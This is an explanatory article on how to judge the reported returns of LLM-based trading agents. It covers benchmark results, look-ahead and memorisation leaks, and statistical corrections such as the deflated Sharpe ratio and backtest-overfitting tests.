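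Researchers applied this method to six models from four companies in rta-bench-1. The agents traded in a rising market (January to November 2026), a slow decline (2022), and a crash followed by a rebound (2020). They started with $100,000, made decisions after every fifth market close, held at most ten stocks, and paid realistic costs. There were 91 runs, some with real company names and some with the names and dates hidden.

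Results were mixed on returns alone. With names hidden, every model trailed the index on average in 2026. All six beat it in 2022, when they kept more than half their money out of stocks. In 2020 only Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the index, returning 25.4%, and it had favoured growth stocks, which rose sharply that year.

After the regression, none of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. Market and style exposure made up 78% of the return in the median run, counting each component by its absolute size. A single run is a weak test because a year of data leaves a standard error of about 7% on alpha, so only an alpha of roughly 14% a year or more would be statistically significant. The average alpha across all the runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.7% to +0.1%, so these agents almost certainly did not have a large edge hidden by the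 noise in single runs.

An analysis of individual decisions led to the same conclusion. It replaced the stock in each purchase or sale with a random one from the same sector on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times. An agent without skill would on average rank at the 50th percentile of these random versions. The agents averaged the 54th, and about as many runs ranked near the bottom as near the top.

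Luck also made it hard to tell the models apart. Two runs of the same model with different seeds differed by an average of 5.2 percentage points, while the best and worst models of 2026 differed by 8.7. If the results are roughly normally distributed, the standard deviation of a single run is about 4.6 points. Even with five runs each, two equally good models could differ by as much as six points by chance.

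Developers can mistake a change in exposure for an improvement in skill. In one study, a prompt rule to keep 30% in cash when the market looked uncertain or weak cut an agent's share in stocks by 30.3 percentage points. None of the prompt rules in that study helped agents choose better stocks. A developer who tested such a rule only on 2022, when stocks fell, would conclude that she had built a better agent, but holding more cash would reduce its gains in the next rebound.

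A simple trend-following rule made 19.0% in 2026 and 67.4% in 2020, beating every model's average return in both years. But it was the best of five textbook rules, and another lost 6.5% in 2026, so its returns don't show what a simple rule normally earns.

Most of the six models were small or mid-size. They worked from a single general-purpose prompt, without tools or long-term memory, and traded shares of large companies that thousands of analysts already follow. The results are strong evidence against that kind of agent, but they don't show how the most capable models would do, or how an agent with private data or its own proven signal would do.

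### News that arrives early

Companies often publish their results just after the stock market closes at 16:00 in New York. A headline from 16:05 carries that day's date, so a backtest that matches news to prices by date will treat the headline as known at the 16:00 close. The simulated agent can then buy at a price from before the news. This error, called look-ahead, can make a losing strategy look profitable.

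*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* measured how the timing of headlines and trades affects the returns of a simple rule. The rule buys a stock for one day after a headline reports that the company beat forecasts or raised its outlook, and bets against the stock after a miss or a cut. It earned 32.0 basis points per trade in 2026 when headlines were matched by date and trades were made at closing prices, but lost 6.7 basis points when headlines were matched by publication time and trades were made at the next opening price.

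The difference came from 178 headlines published after the close, which seemed to earn 103 basis points each when matched by date. If each of them led to one of the rule's 444 trades, the other 266 trades lost about 16 basis points on average. In that case, the rule's whole profit came from news that nobody could have traded on at those prices.

Seeing news early does little to inflate an agent's returns if the agent still pays a price set after the news came out. In another experiment, agents saw the evening's headlines before deciding but bought at the next morning's opening price. Their returns did not improve, because the opening price already reflected the news. A reader should therefore check both when each headline became available and what price the simulated trade used.

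Developers can test for leaks of future data by replaying a run with the data after a certain date replaced by random data. If anything the agent saw before that date changes, its prompt contained later data. When rta-bench-1's developer planted 48 leaks, this check caught all of them if the cut-off fell on a day when the agent made a decision, but missed 12 with fixed cut-off dates. Statistical corrections for luck can't replace this check, because a strategy that uses future data wins reliably.

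### What the model remembers

A language model can leak future information into a backtest even when the data are clean. Its training text includes articles about which companies soared, which collapsed, and when the market turned. If the test period falls before the model's training cutoff, the model may recognise a company and recall what happened to it next.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, saw signs of this in a test on Chinese stocks. They gave a model only prices, volumes and figures calculated from them, with the stock codes either shown or hidden. When it could see the codes, the model called one company a "defensive blue-chip" and decided to buy more, although nothing in the data described its business. When the researchers hid the codes but kept the numbers the same, the model declined to trade in all 25 cases.

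In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much a model's memory of its training data inflates returns. They ran five trading agents, including FinMem and TradingAgents, on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. The tests covered the middle of 2021 and the second half of 2024, and the market rose by a little over 13% in each period. The agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period, and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

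The paper's introduction says that returns become statistically indistinguishable from zero, but its results show them falling by half or somewhat more. Xu and colleagues point out that a drop after the training cutoff does not prove memorisation, because the market changed as well. Very different stocks can do well in two periods with the same overall rise. The developers of the five agents may also have tuned their prompts on older data, which would lower later returns even without memorisation.

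Models retain a lot of market history from training. Li, Zeng and colleagues asked three models 2,000 questions about markets in 2022 and early 2023, and gave partial credit for near misses. Average scores ranged from 85% on prices to 93% on how events had affected prices. In the work on rta-bench-1, GPT-5.6 Luna estimated how individual stocks had moved in 2022 without seeing any data, and its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero.

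A model that remembers a period does not always profit from it, though. In 43 pairs of rta-bench-1 runs that differed only in whether the agent could see names and dates, seeing them raised the return by 1.3 points on average, mainly because the agents held more stock. GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts for 2022 were no better with names than without. Zhu and colleagues gave one model research tools and ran it on ten short periods, and its median result was a loss of 2.1% with names and 1.8% without.

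These paired tests are better evidence than a comparison of 2021 with 2024 because they keep the market the same and change only what the model can recognise. They suggest that memory adds less to returns than *Profit Mirage* implies, at least for small and mid-size models making routine trades in large stocks. An agent that must judge how a famous crisis will unfold could gain much more from memory.

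### Two positive results with the names hidden

Some agents have done well in tests designed to keep them from relying on memory. In Zhu and colleagues' KTD-Fin benchmark, ten models traded shares in the 300 large Chinese companies of the CSI 300 index from January 2024 to April 2026. The benchmark replaced company names with codes and dates with day numbers. Trades were made at the next day's opening price and included costs. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus returned 85.3%, compared with 36.9% for the index, and four other models also beat the index.

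This record is more impressive than most. The test ran for more than two years, the researchers ran each model several times and reported the median, and five models beat the index by 19 to 48 points. The test also included larger models than rta-bench-1, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

Qwen's 85% return is still the best of ten. The ten returns averaged 32.6%, slightly less than the index, with a standard deviation of about 36 points. The best of ten random draws with that average and spread would be about 89%, so a top return of 85% is unsurprising among ten models. This does not prove that Qwen was lucky, because real differences between the models contribute to the spread.

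Zhu and colleagues also divided each return into what the market earned, what the agent's style of stock earned, and what was left for choosing individual stocks:

| Model | Market | Style | Stock selection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +41.8% | +29.2% | −0.7% | +70.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +35.0% | +16.6% | +0.2% | +51.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | +40.0% | +11.8% | −14.9% | +36.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +32.1% | +22.0% | −77.8% | −23.7% |

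Qwen's total return is 70.3% here and 85.3% in the main results. Averaging over runs instead of taking the median may explain some of the gap, but the paper does not reconcile the two. On either figure, almost all of Qwen's return came from the market and from the kinds of stock it favoured. As a group, the models tended to hold volatile stocks that had recently risen. Only Claude Opus 4.7 had a positive stock-selection result, and it was barely above zero.

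Choosing a style that pays off could be a skill, but one period cannot show whether an agent would switch styles when the market turned. An investor can also get the same exposure more cheaply. The best of 18 conventional statistical models in the benchmark made 86.6%, though it too was selected for its results. Its largest fall was 7.4%, compared with 24.5% for Qwen. Qwen's return came close to that model's, even though nobody had trained Qwen on Chinese share prices for the task.

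The masking hid most, but not all, of the clues to the companies' identities. When ten models tried to identify the companies from the masked data, the best model included the right one among its five guesses 10.2% of the time, compared with 1.7% for five random guesses among 300 companies. An agent that follows the same coded stock for two years might find more clues, although identifying the date as well proved very difficult.

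*Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) reports another success with names hidden. Its system, BlindTrade, passes the outputs of four agents to a separately trained trading program. From January to the start of August 2025, its Sharpe ratio was 1.40 ± 0.22 across 20 random seeds. In a longer test over 2024 and 2025, it did best in volatile markets and had less alpha when the market rose steadily.

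The narrow margin comes from rerunning the same seven months, so it leaves out the uncertainty from having only seven months of data. The standard error of a Sharpe ratio due to limited data is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of years, or about 1.3 here. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −1.2 to 4.0.

### JPMorgan's eight agents

In July 2026, JPMorgan strategists described eight agents that shift money between investments as market conditions change. According to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg story, all eight beat the bank's rules-based model and a traditional portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds. The strategists warned that the results came from historical simulations and did not prove that AI can consistently beat the market. They also said they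 were "wary" of letting an agent decide how to allocate assets.

Eight wins out of eight look better than one selected winner, but the eight results may not be independent. The agents traded over the same historical period and may have used similar models and data. If each agent had an independent 50% chance of beating the traditional portfolio, the chance of all eight doing so would be 1 in 256. If they all behaved alike, eight wins would be no more surprising than one. A reader would also need to know whether the bank tested other agents and left them out.

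In a rising market, an agent can easily beat the 60/40 portfolio by holding more stock. If stocks return 12% and bonds 3%, a 60/40 portfolio returns 8.4% and an 80/20 portfolio returns 10.2%. A fairer comparison would be a fixed portfolio with the same average share of stocks as the agents. Beating the bank's own model is more meaningful if that model had similar freedom to hold stocks and paid the same costs.

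Memorisation is a particular worry for this task because the agents had to identify what kind of market they were in, and later articles discuss crashes and recoveries more than other market events. A model given data from March 2020 may have been trained on articles reporting that the market recovered within months. The PYMNTS article gives no test dates, model names, training cutoffs or costs, so its readers cannot tell how much of the success came from prediction rather than memorised outcomes. The bank could test this by rerunning the agents with dates hidden and price levels rescaled, or by publishing their allocations each month from now on.

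### Live tests and backtests

In a live test, the model cannot already know the outcome, because it hasn't happened yet. A live test also prevents the developer from choosing the dates after seeing the prices, as long as she announced the start in advance. Live results are the most direct evidence available on whether an agent can make money now.

But live tests take a long time to distinguish skill from luck. LiveTradeBench ran for 50 trading days, and over that period the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 2.2. An agent would need a ratio of around 4.5 for anyone to rule out luck. An agent with a true ratio of 1, which would be excellent, needs about four years to reach the same level of confidence, and its developer will have replaced the model several times by then.

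Adding accounts does not make up for a short track record. Barton and colleagues followed 3,505 accounts, but only for three weeks in one market, and a different three weeks could have produced a different average.

Tests on live data can also be unrealistic. LiveTradeBench simulated trades using live prices and left out fees and the gap between buying and selling prices. DeepFund, another test on live data, left out transaction fees, as Xu and colleagues note. These results need the same cost checks as a backtest.

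Backtests are better than live tests for explaining a result, because researchers can rerun the same trading days with one thing changed, which is impossible in a live market. In the work on rta-bench-1, some agents traded without headlines and others with headlines about the wrong companies. Neither change measurably reduced their returns, so the news had not been helping them.

A developer can get some of the benefits of both live trading and replays by freezing an agent, announcing the date, and letting it trade live. Afterward, she can replay the period many times with the same model, whose training ended before the period began. The replays show how much the live result depended on the random seed, and she can check the simulated prices and costs against the live record. She has to run a new live test for each new model, because its training data may include the earlier period.

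## Correct the best result for the number of trials

Even with clean data, realistic costs and a complete trial log, the best result of a backtest is still partly luck. Statisticians can correct for that luck in several ways, all of which use the number of trials and the length of the record. Some also use the spread of the trials' results. A reader who has those numbers can do the calculations in a spreadsheet.

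### The Bonferroni correction

If a single test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten independent tests have a 40% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. If the lowest of ten p-values is 0.01, it becomes 0.10, which is no longer significant at the 5% level.

To apply this to a Sharpe ratio, the reader first converts it into a t-statistic, which measures how many standard errors a result is from zero:

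t ≈ Sharpe ratio × √years

A Sharpe ratio of 2.0 over two years gives a t-statistic of 2.83. An agent without skill would do at least that well about 0.23% of the time, so the p-value is 0.0023. If the result was the best of 100 trials, the corrected p-value is 0.23.

Lecture slides by Harvey (2015) show how convincing an uncorrected result can look. They plot 200 random series with an average return of zero, the best of which has a Sharpe ratio of 1 and a t-statistic of 2.91. Someone who saw only that series would calculate a two-sided p-value of about 0.004. Multiplying by 200 to correct for the number of trials raises it to about 0.7. The best of 200 random t-statistics is 2.75 on average, so 2.91 is close to what chance alone would produce.

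### Controlling the share of false discoveries

Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm. That suits a buyer about to put money into a single agent, but it is too strict for someone who is screening hundreds of agents to find 20 worth testing further and can tolerate a few false alarms. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results it accepts.

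The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each one with its rank, divided by the number of tests, times 5%. It finds the last p-value that is under its limit and accepts that result and every result above it in the list. Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, compare several corrections on six p-values:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni (p × 6) | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
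|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0050 | 0.030 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | 0.0090 | 0.054 | 0.0167 |
| 3 | 0.0128 | 0.077 | 0.0250 |
| 4 | 0.0135 | 0.081 | 0.0333 |
| 5 | 0.0450 | 0.270 | 0.0417 |
| 6 | 0.0600 | 0.360 | 0.0500 |

Five of the six strategies look significant without a correction. Four remain significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction and one after Bonferroni. Two remain significant after Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by six, the next by five and so on.

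Benjamini-Hochberg works if the tests are independent or tend to succeed together. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli works under any kind of dependence. It divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/6, or 2.45. The fourth limit becomes 0.0136. The fourth strategy barely passes, so the three above it pass too. Harvey and Liu recommend this version for finance, where they think the rate of false discoveries matters more than whether there are any.

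A developer with one good result out of 100 gains nothing by switching from Bonferroni to Benjamini-Hochberg. Both methods set the limit for the smallest p-value at 5% divided by the number of tests. Benjamini-Hochberg is more lenient only when several results are good.

### The best Sharpe ratio that luck would produce

*The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) presents a correction designed for the best of many backtests. It first calculates the highest Sharpe ratio expected among N strategies without skill, then estimates how confident we can be that the winner beats that threshold.

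Suppose the N measured Sharpe ratios are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. Let Φ⁻¹(p) be the value that a standard normal draw falls below with probability p. On average, one of the N ratios exceeds s × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N). For 100 trials, that threshold is s × Φ⁻¹(0.99), or 2.33 standard deviations.

The best draw is usually near this level, but it sometimes lands far above it and rarely far below, so its average is higher. For large N, the best draw approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for extremes such as a river's highest flood of the year. The average of a Gumbel distribution is its peak plus γ times its spread, where γ is the Euler-Mascheroni constant, about 0.5772. Here the peak is Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N), and the spread is the distance from there to Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e)), where e is about 2.718. Adding the two parts and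 multiplying by s gives the threshold:

SR₀ = s × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Gencay (2026) points out in *What survives honest evaluation?* that the best result from a search of 10,000 candidates has to clear a threshold only about 1.5 times as high as the best from a search of 100, if the results of both searches are equally spread out.

### From the threshold to a probability

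The winner's Sharpe ratio is itself an estimate, so being above the threshold isn't enough. The second formula measures how many standard errors above it the winner is, and turns that into a probability:

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃ × SR + (g₄ − 1)/4 × SR²) )

- DSR is the deflated Sharpe ratio. In spite of its name, it is a probability between 0 and 1.
- SR is the winner's measured Sharpe ratio, and SR₀ is the threshold. Both must be per period, so with daily returns they are daily ratios.
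- T is the number of returns in the record.
- g₃ is the skewness of the returns. It is zero if gains and losses are symmetrical, and negative if the extreme days are mostly losses.
- g₄ is the kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher if extreme days are more common.

Suppose a developer tries 100 configurations over two years of daily, normally distributed returns, and the best has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.0. The 100 ratios have a standard deviation of 0.7. Noise alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1/√2, or 0.71, so the spread is no evidence that the configurations differ in skill.

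1. The expected best of 100 is 0.4228 × 2.326 + 0.5772 × 2.680, or 2.53 standard deviations. (The exact average is 2.51, because the formula is an approximation.)
2. The threshold is 2.53 × 0.7, or 1.77 a year.
3. A year has about 252 trading days, so the daily ratios are the annual ones divided by √252, or 15.87. The winner's is 0.1260 and the threshold is 0.1116.
4. With g₃ = 0 and g₄ = 3, the bottom of the fraction is √(1 + 0.5 × 0.1260²), or 1.004.
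5. Two years have 504 returns, so the winner is (0.1260 − 0.1116) × √503 / 1.004, or 0.32 standard errors above the threshold.
6. Φ(0.32) is about 63%.

If the developer hides the search, a reader will set the threshold to zero. The winner is then 0.1260 × √503 / 1.004, or 2.81 standard errors above zero, and the probability is 99.8%. *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, an earlier paper by the same two researchers, introduced this version as the probabilistic Sharpe ratio, which uses a fixed benchmark instead of one based on the search.

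The shape of the returns matters less here than the number of trials. For an agent that makes small, steady gains and occasionally suffers a large loss (skewness of −3, kurtosis of 20), the uncorrected figure falls from 99.8% to 99.0%, and the deflated figure from 63% to 61%. Both calculations assume that one day's return is unrelated to the next. Real markets have calm and turbulent spells, and *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) derives a different standard error for that case.

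The correction also doesn't detect look-ahead. A strategy that Gencay gave access to the next day's return had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 and a deflated Sharpe ratio of 1.00, the maximum.

### One pre-registered trial

Suppose instead that the developer had written down one configuration, the dates and the measure before seeing any results, and that configuration also scored 2.0. The expected best of one draw is the average, which is zero. (The approximation breaks down at N = 1, so the threshold has to be set to zero by hand.) The deflated figure is therefore 99.8%, the same as the uncorrected one, and is the right number to report in this case.

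Correcting for the number of trials also changes the score of a benchmark that nobody searched for. Gencay gave a buy-and-hold portfolio a score of 0.45 after deflating for the 102 trials in an agent's search for strategies. The same portfolio scored 0.99 when treated as a benchmark chosen in advance.

The chance that an agent is skilled depends on how rare skilled agents are as well as on its score, so a score of 99.8% doesn't mean a 99.8% chance of skill. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists confusing the two among five common errors. Suppose 1,000 developers each pre-register one agent for a two-year test, and 50 of the agents have a true Sharpe ratio of 2.0 while the rest have zero. At the 95% level, about 44 of the skilled agents and about 48 of the others pass, so fewer than half of the agents that pass have any skill.

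### Reducing the ratio instead of testing it

Investors often halve every reported Sharpe ratio to account for the number of trials. Harvey and Liu calculate the correction instead. They convert the ratio into a p-value, correct the p-value for the number of tests, and then find the Sharpe ratio that would have given the corrected p-value in a single test.

In their example, a strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over 20 years, which gives a p-value of 0.0008. If it was the best of 200 independent strategies, the corrected p-value is 1 − (1 − 0.0008)²⁰⁰, or 0.15. A Sharpe ratio of 0.32 would give the same p-value in a single test, so the correction reduces the ratio by almost 60%.

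In Harvey and Liu's results, correcting for the number of trials nearly always cut Sharpe ratios below 0.4 by more than half, while it cut those above 1.0 by a quarter at most. They conclude that halving every ratio is too lenient for weak strategies and too harsh for strong ones.

A high ratio needs a larger correction when the record is short. The developer's 2.0 over two years has a p-value of 0.0047 by Harvey and Liu's method, which counts large losses as well as large gains. Adjusting for 100 tests raises the p-value to 0.37, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.63, a reduction of 69%. The reduction is this large, even though the original ratio was far above 1.0, because two years of data are much weaker evidence than 20.

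Their method can also set a target return in advance. With 20 years of data, volatility of 10% a year and a single test, a strategy has to earn 4.4% a year to be statistically significant. If it is one of 300 strategies tested, it has to earn 7.4% a year under the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction.

### How long a record must be

The t-statistic grows only with the square root of time. An agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs (2/0.6)² years, or about 11, for its expected t-statistic to reach 2, the usual standard for significance. The paper *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019) finds that a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs 43 years to meet the stricter standard of 99.9% confidence.

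Even 11 years is optimistic, because an agent with an expected t-statistic of 2 has only about a 50% chance of reaching 2. It needs about 22 years for an 80% chance of a significant result.

Tests of trading agents are much shorter than this. Xu and colleagues could determine how long the longest continuous test lasted in ten studies that used real market prices, and in eight of them it was under a year. After one year, an agent needs a measured Sharpe ratio of about 2 to reach a t-statistic of 2, even if it was the only agent anyone tried.

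Solving the probability formula for T gives the minimum track record length, which is the number of returns needed to show that a ratio is above some benchmark SR*:

minimum length = 1 + (1 − g₃ × SR + (g₄ − 1)/4 × SR²) × (z / (SR − SR*))²

Here z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With normal returns and a benchmark of zero, an agent with a measured annual ratio of 1.0 needs a track record of 684 trading days, or 2.7 years. An agent with a ratio of 2.0 needs 173 days, about eight months. This rises to 249 days, about a year, if the agent has the occasional large losses described above.

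These lengths assume a single trial. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) warns against confusing them with the minimum backtest length, which depends on the number of trials. It is the length of data needed so that the best Sharpe ratio expected from luck alone stays below a chosen level, usually 1. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) calculate that a researcher should try no more than 45 independent configurations with five years of data, and about seven with two years.

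The developer with 100 configurations would have needed to test all of them for about 4.4 years for the deflated figure to reach 95%, assuming the best one's ratio had stayed at 2.0. A longer test lowers the threshold and makes the estimate of the best configuration's ratio more precise.

An agent that makes many independent bets can demonstrate skill much sooner. If its average profit per bet is 5% of the standard deviation, it needs (2/0.05)², or 1,600, bets for an expected t-statistic of 2. That takes 31 years at one bet a week, but about four months at 20 per trading day. Gencay makes the same point about high-frequency trading firms, which can build up strong evidence in months, while buy-and-hold investors need decades.

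An agent's trades can be correlated, so 20 trades may amount to fewer than 20 independent bets. An agent that buys six cryptocurrencies whenever the market looks strong is making something close to one bet. If an agent holds 20 positions at once and their returns have an average correlation of 0.2, the positions provide about as much information as 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.2), or 4.2, independent positions.

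### A contest of a few weeks

Season 1 of Alpha Arena lasted 17 days. Cryptocurrencies trade every day of the year, so the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio measured over that period is √(365/17), or about 4.6. If six agents had no skill, the best of them would have an annual Sharpe ratio of 5.9 on average, which is 1.27 standard errors above zero.

Suppose the winner of such a contest has a ratio of 8.0, which would be extraordinary in a long record. On its own, this result would give about 95% confidence that the true ratio is above zero. Correcting for the six contestants lowers that confidence to about 66%. To reach 95% after the correction, the winner would need a ratio of around 15.

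These numbers are rough, because seventeen returns are too few to estimate skewness or kurtosis and the formula is most accurate for long records. The threshold of 5.9 also does not account for the overlap between the models' trades, which would lower it, or Nof1's earlier trial runs, which could raise it. A more precise calculation would not change the conclusion, because an agent with a true ratio of 2.0 would need about 21 such contests before its expected t-statistic reached 2.

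### What if the trials are similar?

The formula for the threshold assumes independent trials, but a developer's prompts are often small variations on each other. Xu and colleagues note that a researcher can't determine the number of independent trials by counting such variants.

Correcting for the full number of trials can be much too strict when the trials are correlated. If 100 configurations have Sharpe ratios with a correlation of 0.8, luck inflates the best one about as much as it would inflate the best of five independent trials. The developer's deflated figure would then be about 95% instead of 63%.

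Some researchers estimate the effective number of trials from the eigenvalues of a correlation matrix, which show how many separate patterns the data contain. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* uses this method. Others group strategies whose returns move together. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) does this, and its 2,304 trials fall into nine groups. Over 179 months, its selected strategy had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.09, below the threshold of 0.11, so its deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.40.

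That strategy failed even when the correction used the number of groups, the more generous count. If the researchers had kept the same spread but used all 2,304 trials, the figure would have been about 0.02. When the choice of count makes this much difference, an honest report gives both results.

Near-copies have similar Sharpe ratios, so a log full of them has a small standard deviation, which lowers the threshold. Someone who replaces the full count of trials with the number of groups should therefore also measure the standard deviation between groups, as the South African study did.

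A dishonest developer could exploit the formula by padding the log with copies of an average configuration. If she adds 900 copies to her 100 real trials, the count rises to 1,000, but the standard deviation falls from 0.7 to 0.22, so the threshold drops from 1.77 to 0.72 and the deflated figure rises from 63% to 96%. A reader can guard against this by comparing the reported standard deviation with one divided by the square root of the number of years. If it is much smaller, the trials are probably near-copies, and the reader should ask for the number of groups.

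### What if nobody knows the count?

Most published records don't give enough information for any of these corrections. None of the 18 studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed reported a deflated Sharpe ratio or another correction for multiple trials, and readers can't calculate one from the published averages. Even a careful researcher may struggle to count trials because, as *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) points out, it is hard to know which of an analyst's looks at the data count as tests.

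A reader can still try several trial counts and see at which one the claim fails. If the spread isn't available either, one divided by the square root of the number of years is a reasonable guess. The table shows several counts for the Sharpe ratio of 2.0 over two years, with the spread kept at 0.7. The last column gives the chance that at least one of that many trials would reach 2.0 without skill.

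| Assumed independent trials | Threshold | Deflated Sharpe ratio | Chance that luck alone reaches 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 1.10 | 90% | 2.4% |
| 100 | 1.77 | 63% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 2.28 | 35% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 2.70 | 16% | Nearly 100% |

The two right-hand columns can lead to different conclusions. With ten trials, luck alone would rarely produce a Sharpe ratio of 2.0, so the result is significant at the 5% level, but the deflated figure is still below 95%. The deflated Sharpe ratio is stricter because it tests whether the true ratio is above 1.10, not just above zero.

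The result reaches a deflated figure of 95% only if the developer tried about five configurations or fewer. The more lenient standard in the last column allows about 20. Even without the exact count, a reader can doubt that someone building an agent tried only 20 prompts and settings.

A complete log can raise a different problem, because its trials may not all measure the same thing. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) had logged 545 trials when it evaluated its pre-registered trading strategies, but most of the trials measured things like forecasting accuracy rather than Sharpe ratios. The study therefore calculated the spread of Sharpe ratios from theory, using the length of the test. With 139 days of data, the threshold for one strategy was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4 annualized, and none of the strategies came close. Counting every trial was a strict choice, since the strategies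 had been fixed in advance.

### Does the correction throw away real skill?

The correction often rejects configurations that are actually good. Suppose one of the developer's 100 configurations has an outstanding true Sharpe ratio of 2.0. After 100 trials, a configuration needs a measured ratio of about 2.95 to reach a deflated figure of 95%, and this one has about a 9% chance of doing so over two years. If she had pre-registered it as her only trial, it would have had about an 88% chance of passing at the 95% level.

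A two-year test of 100 configurations contains too little information to separate one good agent from the luckiest of the others, with or without the correction. Reporting the uncorrected figure would only hide that. The developer can improve her chances of telling them apart by trying fewer configurations, testing for longer, or finding a strategy that makes more independent bets.

An agent that fails the test may still have skill, because failing means only that the record is too weak to tell. What to do next depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A deflated figure of 63% may be a good enough reason to keep running an agent with simulated money, but it is a poor reason to give the agent someone's savings.

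## Test whether the chosen result holds on unused data

The corrections for luck use a formula to predict how good the best of many useless strategies would look. A developer can also test the winning strategy directly on data she didn't use to choose it. If she kept the returns of every strategy she tried, she can repeat the choice thousands of times on different parts of the record.

### Repeating the choice

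*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) introduced a method for this called combinatorially symmetric cross-validation. It has four steps:

1. Cut the record into an even number of equal blocks of time.
2. Use half of the blocks to pick the best strategy.
3. Rank that strategy against all the others on the remaining blocks.
4. Repeat this for every possible way of choosing half of the blocks.

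The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of these splits in which the winner ranks below the median.

Suppose a developer has tested four strategies over four quarters, with these percentage returns:

| Strategy | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +8 | +5 | −4 | −1 | +8 |
| B | −3 | 0 | +6 | −2 | +1 |
| C | +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 | +5 |
| D | −2 | −5 | +2 | +7 | +2 |

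Based on the full year, she would publish A. There are six ways to choose two of the four quarters. The method also works with Sharpe ratios, but adding returns keeps the arithmetic short.

| Quarters used to choose | Winner | Return in those quarters | Return in the other two | Rank in the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1, Q2 | A | +13 | −5 | 4th |
| Q1, Q3 | A | +4 | +4 | 1st |
| Q1, Q4 | A | +7 | +1 | 3rd |
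| Q2, Q3 | B | +6 | −5 | 4th |
| Q2, Q4 | A | +4 | +4 | 1st |
| Q3, Q4 | D | +9 | −7 | 4th |

The winner ranks in the bottom half in four of the six splits, so the probability of backtest overfitting is 67%. On average, the winners make 7.2% in the quarters used to choose them and lose 1.3% in the other quarters. C never wins a split, but it makes 2.5% over an average pair of quarters.

Papers usually convert each rank into a logit, ln(ω / (1 − ω)), where ω is the winner's rank counted from the bottom, divided by one more than the number of strategies. Last place out of four gives ω = 0.2 and a logit of −1.39. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of logits at or below zero.

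If the strategies are independent and none has skill, the winner is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so the expected figure is 50%. A result near 50% means picking the past winner worked no better than picking at random. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a strategy if the figure is above 5%.

They show what the method adds by applying it to a monthly trading rule with 8,800 possible settings. On four years of random prices, the best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a test that ignored the search put the chance of a true ratio below zero at under 1%. But the probability of backtest overfitting was 55%. When the researchers made prices tend to rise at the start of each month, the best version's Sharpe ratio was only slightly higher, at 1.54, but the probability of backtest overfitting fell to 13%.

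A real record needs more than four blocks. Bailey and colleagues recommend 16, which gives 12,870 splits. If those were independent tests, the margin of error would be under one percentage point. But every split rearranges the same 16 blocks, and *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* criticises the method's inventors for not examining how strongly the test halves are correlated. Data from a different four years could give a very different figure, and the margin of error doesn't account for that.

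A high figure also doesn't prove that every strategy is bad. If all the candidates are equally good, their ranking is luck, so the winner will often fall below the median on the unused data while still making money.

### The Reality Check

*A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) compares the problem to a newsletter scam. A fraudster sends free market predictions to 10,240 people, telling half that prices will rise next week and half that they will fall. Each week he writes again only to those who got the correct prediction, and splits them the same way. After ten weeks, ten people have seen ten correct predictions and may pay for the next one.

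White's test measures whether the best strategy beats a benchmark by more than such a search would produce by chance:

1. Subtract the benchmark's return from each strategy's return on each day. Then subtract each strategy's own average, so that none has an edge.
2. Build an artificial history by drawing blocks of days at random, allowing repeats, and using the same days for every strategy.
3. Record the best result that any strategy achieves in this history.
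4. Repeat at least 500 times. The p-value is the share of artificial histories in which the best result is at least as good as the real one.

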